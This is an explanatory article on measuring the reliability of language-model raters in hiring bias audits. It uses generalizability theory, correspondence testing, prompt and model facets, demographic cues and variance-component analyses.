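# Measuring the reliability of language models as raters before trusting their bias estimates

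## How a language model's scores become a bias estimate

A language-model rater is a language model instructed to score, rank, or accept and reject items such as résumés, essays, patient records or loan files. To check such a rater for bias, researchers usually submit the same application under names that suggest different races or genders and compare the scores. The average difference is the group gap. How far to trust it depends partly on how much it would change with a differently worded instruction, another model or another kind of answer. Researchers in educational measurement have studied questions like this since the 1970s using generalizability theory, which was designed for human examiners.

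### What the rater does

The input consists of the profile, which is the application, essay or case to be scored, and the prompt, which typically gives the model a role, describes the task and fixes the form of the answer. Many prompts also contain a rubric that lists the criteria and explains each point on the scale. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) gave models a job description for a teaching post, a résumé and a video interview transcript. They asked for a short prose summary and then scores from 1 to 5 for experience, professionalism, fit and an overall recommendation, with 1 meaning "definitely do not hire" and 5 meaning "definitely hire". In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked for a single word, yes or no.

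The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software around it picks one. Temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable fragment, so the same input should give the same answer. At higher temperatures, a résumé that gets a 4 on one call may get a 3 on the next. Each repeated call with exactly the same input is called a run.

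### The correspondence audit

British researchers were already sending employers matched written applications around 1970, long before language models existed. IZA World of Labor's *Correspondence testing studies* describes the method as sending pairs of applications that are identical except for a characteristic signalling membership of a group. This characteristic, most often a name, is the demographic cue.

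In the classic American version, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. They chose names that Massachusetts birth records showed to be far more common in one racial group than in the other, then checked in a street survey whether people read the names as intended. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the résumés with White-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with African-American-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Because the researchers had assigned the names at random, the quality of the résumés could not explain the difference.

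Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged the method's limits. It measures callbacks, not whether applicants get the job. Some employers may not notice a name or connect it with race, and people with racially distinctive names do not represent everyone in their racial group.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average. Men and women fared about equally on average, but the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so someone testing a single company could have found bias in either direction.

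Researchers can submit the same profile to a language model under two names and compare the scores directly, because separate calls to the model share no memory. In the field version, an employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would probably notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan typically sent each employer four different résumés and relied on random assignment to balance the differences between the résumés. Gaebler and colleagues turned each of 801 real applications into eight versions, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, by swapping names, pronouns and a few other details.

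### One résumé under two names

To create one pair in their audit, Gao and colleagues use a real job posting and an invented candidate with a degree, a grade average and a list of past employers. They put a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh, at the top and send the application to the model, with instructions to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone screen. They then send it again, changing only the name, for example to Lakisha Washington.

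A pair counts as zero if both answers are the same, plus one if only Emily gets a yes, and minus one if only Lakisha does. A single pair is weak evidence of bias, because the candidate may be so close to the model's borderline that almost any edit would flip the answer.

Gao and colleagues built 24,024 such pairs, four for each of 6,006 postings, and gave them all to fourteen models. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the two answers matched in about 94 percent of pairs. Only the White name got a yes in 953 of the remaining pairs, and only the Black name did in 443. The difference is 510 pairs, or 2.12 percent of the total, so the group gap is 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. When the rater gives scores instead of yes or no, each pair contributes a difference in points, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

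The confidence interval comes from a resampling procedure called the bootstrap. A computer draws 6,006 postings at random from the original 6,006, allowing repeats, so some postings appear more than once and others drop out. It recalculates the gap, repeats both steps 2,000 times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the range is 1.82 to 2.43 points, well above zero.

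### What the interval leaves out

Each resample changes only the postings and the candidates and answers attached to them. The interval therefore describes how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the audit with new postings and candidates and kept everything else the same. The estimate also depends on several other choices.

| Choice | Setting used by Gao and colleagues | Does the interval reflect it? |
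|---|---|---|
| Posting and profile | 6,006 postings, four pairs each | Yes |
| Run | One call per version, temperature 0 | Yes, mixed in with the profiles |
| Particular names | Random draws from published lists | Partly |
| Type of cue | Names only | No |
| Prompt wording | One text | No |
| Rubric wording | No stated criteria | No |
| Answer format | One word, yes or no | No |
| Model | Fourteen, each with its own interval | No |

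The interval already includes ordinary run-to-run noise, because randomness in individual answers makes the pairs more scattered, and more scatter widens the interval. It would not include a shift that affects a whole batch of calls. One possible sign of such a shift is that in the same audit GPT-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, answered yes for 13 percent of candidates in the race comparison and 45 percent in the gender comparison, under the same prompt. Gao and colleagues do not comment on this difference, which may instead come from the extended set of profiles used in the gender comparison. The entry for names is "partly" because the same names recur under many postings, while the bootstrap treats the postings as unrelated.

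The choices marked "no" can matter a great deal. With the prompt and pairs held constant, the race gap across the fourteen models ranges from 2.12 points in favour of White names to 3.01 points in favour of Black names, although no single model's interval is much wider than one point. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes two results on cues and formats. Tonneau and colleagues, using 14.8 million prompts, found that different cues for the same group change a model's responses in only partly overlapping ways, so the size and even the direction of a measured bias depend on the cue. Vohra and Ravikiran found that switching between rating candidates and ranking them had effects comparable to those of the names.

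The evidence on prompt wording is more mixed. Gaebler and colleagues produced four rewordings of their prompt by machine-translating it into a foreign language and back, and the gaps moved only slightly more than estimation error would predict. That is reassuring for their study, but they tested only four rewordings on one model. Rewording a rubric is riskier than rewording the rest of a prompt, because it can easily change what the rater is scoring. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument rather than a different prompt.

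An audit with one prompt and one model is in some ways like a field experiment on one employer, which can measure that employer very precisely.

### Why the numbers are in dispute

Published audits differ in several of these choices at once, and their results disagree. Between 2024 and 2026, some researchers reported gaps favouring women and minority applicants, others reported gaps favouring men or White applicants, and others found no gap. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reported higher salary estimates for the male version of a résumé in every combination of model and recruiter role tested. But besides changing the name, the résumés described the woman as "understanding" and a "people manager" and the man as "technical" and a "technical lead", and part of the gap came from those descriptions.

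The law has begun to require similar numbers. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit. The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and requires conformity assessments for them. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to most of the largest American companies, must face class-action claims of discrimination based on race, sex and age.

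Unlike a correspondence audit, the New York audit compares the selection rates of groups of actual applicants, so its results mix real differences between the applicants with the effects of the tool. The results also depend on the passing score the employer chooses. When Gaebler and colleagues ran this comparison on their real applicants, Black candidates had a higher selection rate than White candidates if only a score of 5 counted as a pass, and a lower one if a 4 was enough, though the estimates were imprecise.

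### Reliability and its several sources of error

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it and changes only conditions that should not matter. Validity is how well the measurement captures what it is meant to measure, so a rater's scores can be reliable without being valid.

Studies of language-model raters increasingly report agreement between runs, which is a narrow kind of reliability. Kishore demonstrates this with simulated scores for 120 short texts by learners of English, from three models, four prompt wordings and five runs. Agreement between runs of the same model and prompt was between .91 and .94, where 1 is perfect. Once differences between prompts and models also counted as error, the reliability of a single score fell to .74. Kishore had also built in a bonus for longer texts, and no check of reliability or of agreement with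 human raters revealed it. The sizes of these effects are invented and don't describe any actual model, but the mechanism applies to real ones. Runs agree because they repeat the same quirks of their prompt and model.

Human testing faced the same problem earlier. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus a single error term, which combines every source of error, such as a harsh examiner, an unlucky essay topic or a bad day. In 1972 Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam published the full treatment of an alternative, generalizability theory, which splits the error into several named terms. Later work mostly cites Robert Brennan's 2001 book.

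In *Generalizability Theory* (1992), Brennan gives the example of an investigator who wants to measure how well people write. She can choose among many essay topics and many raters. Topics and raters are the two facets of her measurement. A facet is a set of similar conditions, any of which she would accept. The people are not a facet because they are what she is measuring.

She starts with a G study (G for generalizability), in which a sample of people write on several topics and several raters mark every essay. From the scores she estimates variance components, the parts of the total variance that come from each source. In Brennan's invented figures, lasting differences between writers contribute .25. Differences in topic difficulty add .06, and differences in raters' severity, meaning how harsh or lenient they are in general, add .02. The largest source of error, at .15, is that different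 people write well on different topics, such as travel or politics. Raters' disagreement about who the better writers are contributes much less, at .04. The remaining .12 is not attributed to any particular source.

A D study (D for decision) uses those components to predict how well a planned test would work. Averaging over more topics or raters shrinks the errors that come from each. If an investigator can collect six readings per person and cares only about ranking people correctly, using three topics and two raters means that about 74 percent of the variance in the average scores reflects real differences between writers. With one topic and six raters, the figure drops to about 59 percent, because adding raters doesn't reduce the error that comes from judging each writer on a single essay.

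Real data often look like this. Brennan's *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* analyses a California science test in which students did five practical tasks and three raters marked each one. The variance component for differences in rater severity was .003, and the one for raters ranking students differently was zero, so checking agreement between raters would have revealed almost no problem. But the component for students doing relatively better on some tasks than on others was .493, larger than the .298 for differences between students.

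For a language-model rater, the facets are prompts, models, runs and cues instead of topics and examiners. A bias audit measures the difference in scores between two versions of each profile, not the scores themselves. A prompt that lowers every score by half a point therefore doesn't change the gap between groups, but one that lowers only one group's scores does.

Neither effect is visible in a study that uses only one prompt. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the American National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), calls this "the problem of one" and explains that a study with a single condition of a facet (here, the prompt) cannot estimate how much that facet contributes, and that reliability figures that ignore it are biased. Scoring more postings would not have shown Gao and colleagues how much their gap depends on the wording of their prompt.

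## Deciding which conditions the bias estimate must hold across

Whether Gao and colleagues needed to know that depends on what their bias estimate is meant to describe. An employer that screens every applicant with one model and one prompt only needs to know the gap under that model and prompt, and can ignore other wordings. Someone who wants to say that language models discriminate in hiring needs a gap that holds across many models and prompts, most of which no auditor will try. Scores that support the first claim well may barely support the second, so the auditor should write down the claim before collecting any scores.

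### Two claims and their universes

The universe of admissible conditions is the full set of prompts, models, cues and other conditions that the auditor would accept as equally good for the purpose. A facet is random if the levels in the audit are a sample from a wider set to which the result should extend, and fixed if the result concerns only the levels used. Huebner, Skar and Huang explain the difference in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* by imagining that a second team repeats the study. A facet is random if that team could replace its levels with similar ones, and fixed if the team would have to keep the same levels.

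| Facet | "This model under this deployed prompt" | "Language models in hiring" |
|---|---|---|
| Profile and posting | Random, from this employer | Random, from many employers |
| Prompt wording | Fixed | Random |
| Rubric | Fixed | Random |
| Model | Fixed | Random |
| Answer format | Fixed | Fixed, one result per format |
| Surrounding context | Fixed template | Random |
| Type of cue | Fixed, one result per type | Fixed, one result per type |
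| Particular names | Random | Random |
| Run | Random | Random |

Many audits fall between the two columns. Outside researchers rarely know an employer's prompt, so even a claim about one named model usually needs a random prompt facet. Employers also edit their prompts, so a finding that should hold after the next edit needs one too. If the claim is about the deployed prompt, the auditor has to use that exact prompt. An employer that settles on one phrasing also gets that phrasing's error, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out.

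Fixing a facet makes results look more reliable. In Kishore's simulated data, real differences between texts have a variance of 1.089. The models' disagreements about which texts are better have a variance of .154, which falls to .051 when scores are averaged over three models. With four prompts and one run, the other errors that affect the ranking add .028. The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance in the averaged scores that reflects real differences between texts, when only their order matters. If the models are treated as random, the .051 is error, and the coefficient is 1.089 / 1.168, or .93. If they are treated as fixed, the target becomes the average opinion of these three models, so the .051 counts as part of the real differences and the coefficient is 1.140 / 1.168, or .98. Both coefficients come from the same scores, and the higher one is valid only for claims about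 those three models.

The same applies to a group gap. Gao and colleagues found race gaps that favoured White names for some models and Black names for others. Treating the model as fixed gives fourteen separate findings, while treating it as random turns the spread between them into uncertainty about the gap in the next model. It is a mistake to calculate an interval that covers only the tested models and then claim in the title that the result holds for language models in general.

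*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats items and prompt wordings as random, and models and temperature as fixed. Messing reasons that people choose a model deliberately and seldom want to generalize to a population of models, while temperature is more like a dose. This approach suits an employer auditing its own tool, but not a paper that draws conclusions about language models in general.

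### Another sample or another instrument

For each random facet, a variant belongs in the auditor's sample if it is another way of taking the same measurement. If it measures something else, its disagreement with the other variants isn't measurement error.

Messing requires all variants of a prompt to keep the same task or rubric, inserted material, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring mode, but they can differ in role description or sentence order. A single variant that breaks these rules can greatly inflate the variance attributed to wording. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Messing found that four prompt wordings accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance of the estimated accuracy. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Including that wording and scoring the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share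 to 70 percent.

The order in which a rubric lists its descriptors affects the scores. Listing them from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5 leaves every definition intact, so both orders belong to the same instrument. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated five descriptors through every position, so that a rater with no position preference would choose each position 20 percent of the time. When rating summaries, Google's Gemma-3-27B chose the last descriptor 31.4 percent of the time and the first 11.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often, at 27.8 percent, and the last 16.8 percent of the time. Where the raters compared several answers to the same question, reordering the descriptors changed the winner for 15 to 41 percent of questions. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that scores also shift with the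 labels on the scale, such as letters or Roman numerals in place of numbers. Since the direction of the order effect differs between models, no order is neutral, and the auditor should sample several.

Adding a criterion to a rubric creates a different instrument. Suppose one rubric covers only teaching experience and another also covers cultural fit. Cultural fit is vaguer, so a name may influence the model's judgment of it more easily than its count of years taught. If the gap is zero under the first rubric and 0.3 points under the second, the auditor should report both gaps rather than their average of 0.15, which describes neither rubric.

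The broad claim about hiring, however, does require different rubrics. Huebner and colleagues discuss a similar problem with eight scales for children's writing, ranging from audience awareness to punctuation. The scales are plausibly fixed for a claim about writing in mother-tongue lessons, but they are more like a sample for a claim about writing in general, since second-language teachers would probably have chosen others. To support the broad hiring claim, the auditor should collect whole rubrics from different employers, treat them as a separate facet, and paraphrase each one separately. Mixing rubrics with paraphrases would make a model look sensitive to wording when it was responding to content.

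The sources disagree on answer format. Kishore lets the requested output vary between equivalent prompts, while Messing holds the answer format constant. They may mean different things by format. Asking for "4" rather than "Score: 4" doesn't change the question. Replacing a five-point scale with yes or no changes the unit of the gap from scale points to percentage points, and the two can't sensibly be averaged together. Replacing rating with ranking causes the same problem. A reversed scale, on which 1 is best, is a harder case, but it is admissible because it asks the same question and its scores convert back exactly. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) measures the effect of reversing the scale by converting the scores to a common scale and comparing the disagreement between the two directions with the disagreement between repeated runs.

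If the auditor treats models as random, they have to consider how closely the models are related. Models from one vendor share training data and methods, so a quirk in one is likely to appear in the others. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested twenty-five raters from six providers, and two of their four claims failed once they grouped the raters by vendor. Gao and colleagues' fourteen models include at least two from OpenAI, so they provide fewer than fourteen independent pieces of evidence. A model updated under an old name is a different model, so the version belongs in the record.

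The surrounding context is everything else in the input, including the job posting, the company description and any other candidates. Postings are easy to sample. Realistic detail about the company is better kept as a separate fixed condition, because adding it may change the gap. The software around the model matters too. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a rater agreed with itself much less often inside an agent harness (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) than when called directly. A gap measured by direct calls may therefore differ from the gap in a product built on the same model.

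Runs are random under either claim, since no particular draw is of interest. The temperature should be the one the employer uses. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, sent identical prompts five times and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was .89 at a temperature close to zero and .39 at 0.7.

### Checking that paraphrases are equivalent

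Subasic and colleagues then varied the wording of the rating instructions. They had a language model write four paraphrases of each instruction, and asked people to rate how much each pair of instructions called for the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100. With temperature still near zero, agreement between the wordings fell from .89 to .24 by their headline figure, or to .40 when their results are averaged across tasks. Freelance annotators who worked from the same wordings agreed at .80.

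Some of the models' disagreement may be reasonable. One instruction asks whether a reply is "understandable", and its paraphrase asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". Tax guidance, for example, is often understandable but not easy to comprehend. But the annotators saw the same wordings and mostly agreed, so imperfect paraphrases can't fully explain the models' disagreement.

Cases like this are the main argument for having experts check the paraphrases. A recruiter would notice that "qualified candidate" and "strong candidate" set different bars. Kishore recommends that two experts confirm equivalence before data collection. The check takes little work because, as Bellibatlu and colleagues note, equivalence is a property of the instructions, not the items. Checking seven paraphrases against an original takes seven comparisons, however many résumés the audit includes.

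The experts should choose the conditions before they see any scores. An auditor who drops a wording because it produced an odd gap removes the variation that the audit is supposed to measure.

Automatic checks can first remove unsuitable instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues' program checks that two instructions request the same set of answers, that neither reverses the question, that both use the vocabulary of their task, and that they aren't near-copies. An earlier version of their benchmark contained an instruction that reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated the measured disagreement for every rater. They acknowledge that passing these checks doesn't prove that two instructions ask for the same judgement. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) goes further by using two language models to confirm that a paraphrase is interchangeable with the original, and a third to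 confirm that each implies the other. But these models have no information about which distinctions matter to a particular employer. Subasic and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how similar two wordings were in meaning and how well their scores agreed (a correlation of −.11).

A paraphrase that introduces a new standard makes the prompt facet look larger than it is, while a set of near-copies makes it look smaller and leads the auditor to conclude that wording doesn't matter. Gaebler and colleagues' back-translated rewordings may be near-copies, since back-translation often returns something close to the original. A better set keeps the meaning but changes most of the words.

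### How much the cue matters

Audits often use a single type of cue, usually names, and draw conclusions about race or gender. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether other cues would have led to the same conclusions. They started from 501 requests for advice about health, salaries and the law, and expanded them to 14,440 by varying details such as symptoms, jobs and cities. They then signalled the user's race or gender in four ways:

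- a first name, from one of three published lists, in a note at the top of the prompt
- a translation of the request into African American Vernacular English (for race only)
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group
- a direct statement, such as "User is a Black male"

Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2 received the resulting 14.8 million prompts. The models advised people rather than scoring them, so the results apply to raters only by analogy. The question about how much salary the user should request is the closest to a rating task.

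For each request, Tonneau and colleagues measured the difference between the answer with a cue and the answer without one. They then correlated these differences across requests for pairs of cues that signalled the same racial group.

| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | .99 |
| Earlier conversations from different datasets | .92 |
| Names and direct statements | .84 |
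| Earlier conversations and other types of cue | .70 |
| Dialect and other types of cue | .49 |

The type of cue mattered more than the group. Black and White versions of the same cue correlated at .98, while different types of cue for the same group correlated at .66 on average. For names alone, the Black and White versions correlated at about .99, as highly as two lists of names for the same group. Most of the shift must therefore come from adding a line with a name, whatever the name is, so these correlations are weak evidence about bias, which concerns the small remaining difference between the groups.

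Comparing the gaps between groups is more useful. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users for each cue in all nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender. They also classified each cue's result as favouring one group, the other or neither, and took the most common classification in each combination as the reference. Individual cues disagreed with the reference in 32.4 percent of cases for race (23 of 71) and 22.6 percent for gender (14 of 62).

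Tonneau and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that an audit with one cue would get the direction of the gap wrong that often. "No difference" is one of the three verdicts, so a cue can disagree with the majority without pointing the opposite way. Some of the reversals are also tiny. GPT-5.2's ratio of women's to men's recommended salaries ranged only from 0.999 to 1.007, but with so many prompts even differences that small count as a reversal. And three of the seven or eight sets of cues are name lists with similar effects, which makes any majority verdict more likely to match the one from names. Elsewhere the choice of cue made a practical difference. OLMo2's ratio of Black to White salaries ranged from 0.92, under dialect, to 1.006, so an auditor could have found an 8 percent penalty or practically none.

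*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues, none of them dialect, on seven models and found that conclusions about group differences depended heavily on the cue. Out of 24 combinations of task and demographic attribute, groups differed significantly in one when a name appeared in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and in 20 when users stated their own identity. The correlations between cues were high, at .91 to .96, but they compared the answers themselves, not the shifts from an answer without a cue, and a question that gets a yes under one cue will usually get a yes under another.

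### Whether names and dialect measure the same thing

One could object that when bias estimates based on names and on dialect differ, the difference is not measurement error. A name suggests an applicant's race and perhaps their class, while dialect is a way of writing. A rater might penalize dialect and ignore names, in which case audits of the two would give different results and both be correct.

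The evidence mostly supports the objection. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess each user's race from the same prompts. GPT-5.2 guessed Black for 99.3 percent of users when the prompt directly stated that they were Black, but for only 9.7 percent when they wrote in dialect and less than 1 percent when the prompt included an earlier conversation. OLMo2 never guessed Black from dialect, yet its dialect gaps were the largest of the three models. It seems to have responded to the writing without connecting it to race, though a model's guess on request may not reveal what drives its other answers. Cues also change other features of the prompt. The earlier conversations lengthened the average prompt from 42 words to 182 or 288, depending on the dataset, and made it more polite.

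Whether the disagreement is error therefore depends on the claim. If the claim is that a rater marks down Black applicants however it learns their race, the type of cue is random, and disagreement between names and dialect makes the claim less certain. Few audits could support that claim, because four types of cue are a small sample and it is hard to say what they are a sample of. If the claim is only that a rater marks down applicants with distinctively Black names, the type of cue is fixed and only the names are random. The narrower claim is usually the better choice. The auditor can't generalize about race from it, but can report a penalty for dialect separately instead of averaging it with the other cues. Tonneau and colleagues likewise recommend reporting each cue separately, along with the range.

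The names should come from more than one list. GPT-5.2 guessed that 35.6 percent of users with Black names from one list were Black, compared with 8.6 percent for another list.

### A specification to copy

A hospital group wants to audit the model that scores its applications for nursing jobs. Its staff rewrite the instruction every few months, so the result has to hold across wordings. The specification for this invented audit could read:

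> We claim that when this version of the model scores nursing applications on our rubric, a distinctively Black first name changes the average score by the reported amount, compared with a distinctively White one. The claim covers any instruction equivalent to our current one, but not other models, rubrics, occupations or signals of race.

| Facet | Status | Admissible | Outside the universe |
|---|---|---|---|
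| Profile and posting | Random | Last year's nursing applications and the postings they answered | Other occupations |
| Prompt wording | Random | The current instruction and seven paraphrases | Any change to the task or the hiring standard |
| Rubric | Content fixed, order random | The hospital's four criteria, with criteria and descriptors in any order | Added, dropped or redefined criteria |
| Model | Fixed | One version, with its identifier and access dates | Later versions |
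| Answer format | Fixed | A whole number from 1 to 5 | Yes or no, ranking |
| Surrounding context | Fixed | The hospital's standard template, in its own software | Direct calls to the model |
| Type of cue | Fixed | First name | Dialect, stated identity |
| Particular names | Random | Names from three published lists | Names that a pretest finds ambiguous |
| Run | Random | Repeated calls at the hospital's temperature setting | Other temperatures |

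> Before anyone collects scores, two nursing recruiters compare each paraphrase with the current instruction, and both must agree that it calls for the same judgement. The auditors publish every wording, including those the recruiters rejected, and keep every accepted wording in the analysis whatever gap it produces. They also report how many answers contain no valid score, separately for each wording and each group of names.

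## Measuring how far scores depend on prompt, model and run

A specification like the hospital's lists the conditions that could have been different. An auditor can measure how much each one matters by running a G study of the scores before comparing groups. The study shows which facets affect a rater's scores and which ones the auditor can sample with only a few conditions, but it does not yet give the uncertainty of a group gap.

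### What goes into a single score

Suppose an auditor scores every profile under several prompts and with several models, and repeats each combination a few times. Generalizability theory treats each score as an overall average plus a series of deviations from it. In Kishore's version, with *d* standing for a deviation, the score of profile *p* under prompt *q*, by model *m*, on run *r*, is

$$X_{pqmr} = \mu + d_p + d_q + d_m + d_{pq} + d_{pm} + d_{qm} + d_{pqm} + d_{r:pqm}$$

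Here μ is the average of all the scores. A term with one subscript letter is the effect of a profile, prompt or model alone. For example, $d_q$ is a prompt's severity, the amount by which it raises or lowers scores in general. A term with several subscript letters is an interaction, so $d_{pq}$ is the amount by which a prompt raises or lowers one profile's scores beyond the prompt's severity. The colon in the last term means that runs are nested. Each run belongs to one combination of profile, prompt and model, so the first run of one model doesn't correspond to the first run of another. The last term also includes any error that the other terms don't explain.

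Suppose two applicants score 4 and 3 under the first wording of an instruction. If a second wording gives them 3 and 2, it is harsher by one point on both and keeps them in the same order, so the change is one of severity and is part of $d_q$. If it gives them 3 and 4, the average stays the same but the order reverses, so the change is an interaction and is part of $d_{pq}$.

The variance component for each term is the variance of that deviation across the universe of admissible conditions. Researchers usually estimate the components with a mixed model, a regression that treats each effect as a random draw from a distribution with its own variance. In the statistics language R, this takes one command:

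```
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1|profile) + (1|prompt) + (1|model)
     + (1|profile:prompt) + (1|profile:model) + (1|prompt:model)
     + (1|profile:prompt:model))
```

Each term in brackets adds one component, and the variance left over is the run component. When every combination has the same number of scores, the older analysis of variance formulas give the same estimates. The mixed model also works when scores are missing, as happens when a language model returns an answer without a valid score. Kishore deleted 3 percent of the ratings at random, and no component changed by more than .001. Real gaps may not be random, though, if one wording produces more unusable answers than the others.

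The method assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. When the scale is short and many scores are at the top or bottom, Kishore advises checking the results against an ordinal model, which uses only the order of the scores.

### Two kinds of error and two coefficients

When an auditor averages scores over several conditions, the relative error variance contains only the components that change the order of the profiles, each divided by the number of conditions in the average:

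$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{pq}}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pm}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pqm}}{n_q n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{r:pqm}}{n_q n_m n_r}$$

The absolute error variance adds the components that raise or lower all the scores together:

$$\sigma^2(\Delta) = \sigma^2(\delta) + \frac{\sigma^2_q}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_m}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{qm}}{n_q n_m}$$

The generalizability coefficient uses the first error and the dependability coefficient uses the second:

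$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2(\delta)} \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2(\Delta)}$$

An employer that interviews the ten best applicants needs the generalizability coefficient, because a harsh prompt that lowers every score equally leaves the same ten at the top. An employer that interviews everyone who scores at least 4 needs the dependability coefficient, because the same prompt can change who passes. Severity also matters for a bias audit when there is a pass mark. A harsher prompt doesn't affect the gap in average scores between groups, but it changes which applicants are close to the pass mark, which can change the gap in acceptance rates.

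### A worked example with simulated scores

Kishore's simulated scores show how the formulas work. Each of the 120 texts is a request to a professor for more time on an assignment, scored from 0 to 5. With three models, four wordings and five runs of each combination, there are 7,200 scores. Because the scores are simulated, the components below are only illustrations.

| Component | Meaning | Variance | Share |
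|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Lasting differences between texts | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Prompt | Some wordings are harsher | .053 | 3.3% |
| Model | Some models are harsher | .077 | 4.8% |
| Text × prompt | Wordings reorder the texts | .052 | 3.2% |
| Text × model | Models reorder the texts | .154 | 9.5% |
| Prompt × model | A wording is harsher with some models | .009 | 0.5% |
| Text × prompt × model | Particular combinations reorder the texts | .072 | 4.5% |
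| Run | Repeated calls differ, plus unexplained error | .108 | 6.7% |

The first component includes anything that all the raters reward consistently, such as length.

For a single call, the generalizability coefficient is 1.089 / (1.089 + .052 + .154 + .072 + .108), or .74, and the dependability coefficient is .67. Agreement between runs is higher, at .91 to .94, because there the three interactions with the text count as real differences between texts. Adding them to the numerator gives (1.089 + .052 + .154 + .072) / 1.475, or .93.

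Fixing only the model gives an intermediate coefficient of .84 for a single call. This value applies to claims about one named model under any wording. Fixing a facet also raises the dependability coefficient. With four prompts and three models, fixing the models raises it from .90 to .96.

Kishore then used the components in a D study to compare designs.

| Prompts × models × runs | Calls per text | Generalizability | Dependability |
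|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | .74 | .67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | .78 | .71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | .84 | .78 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | .87 | .82 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | .88 | .84 |
| 2 × 3 × 1 | 6 | .91 | .87 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | .93 | .90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | .94 | .91 |

Extra runs help least because the number of runs divides only the last component, run noise. The other .278 of relative error remains, so even an unlimited number of runs with one prompt and one model would only bring the coefficient to .80. Adding a model reduces the text-by-model interaction, the three-way interaction and the run noise together, so one call to each of three models gives a higher coefficient than five calls to one model.

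The severity components are much less certain than they appear in the table. With three models, the 95 percent interval for differences in their severity runs from .020 to 4.136, and with four wordings, the interval for prompts runs from .016 to .996. Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings, since they are easy to add, and recommends treating the models as fixed if only a few are available. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* gives similar evidence from 200 simulated studies of a rater that is perfectly consistent unless the wording changes. With three wordings in each study, the estimates of the wording component averaged .177, close to the true value of .175, but their standard deviation was .183, larger than the component itself. In the middle 90 percent of the studies, the estimated dependability coefficient ranged from .67 to .99.

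### Twelve models and 977 real essays

The simulation doesn't show whether real models disagree this much. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested twelve models from four providers on 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters scored each essay. Every model scored every essay three times at a temperature of 0.7, except that one model became unavailable before scoring the English essays.

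The variance components for the Portuguese essays follow. In the original table, "prompt" means the essay topic given to the student, not the instruction to the model.

| Component | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay, within topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Model severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Model × topic | 245 | 1.0% |
| Model × essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Run | 1,877 | 7.8% |

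As in the simulation, run noise adds less error than disagreement between models about which essays are better. If differences between topics count as real, a single call has a generalizability coefficient of .72 and a dependability coefficient of .60, based on these figures. Three runs of one model would raise the generalizability coefficient to .77, while one run from each of three models would raise it to .89.

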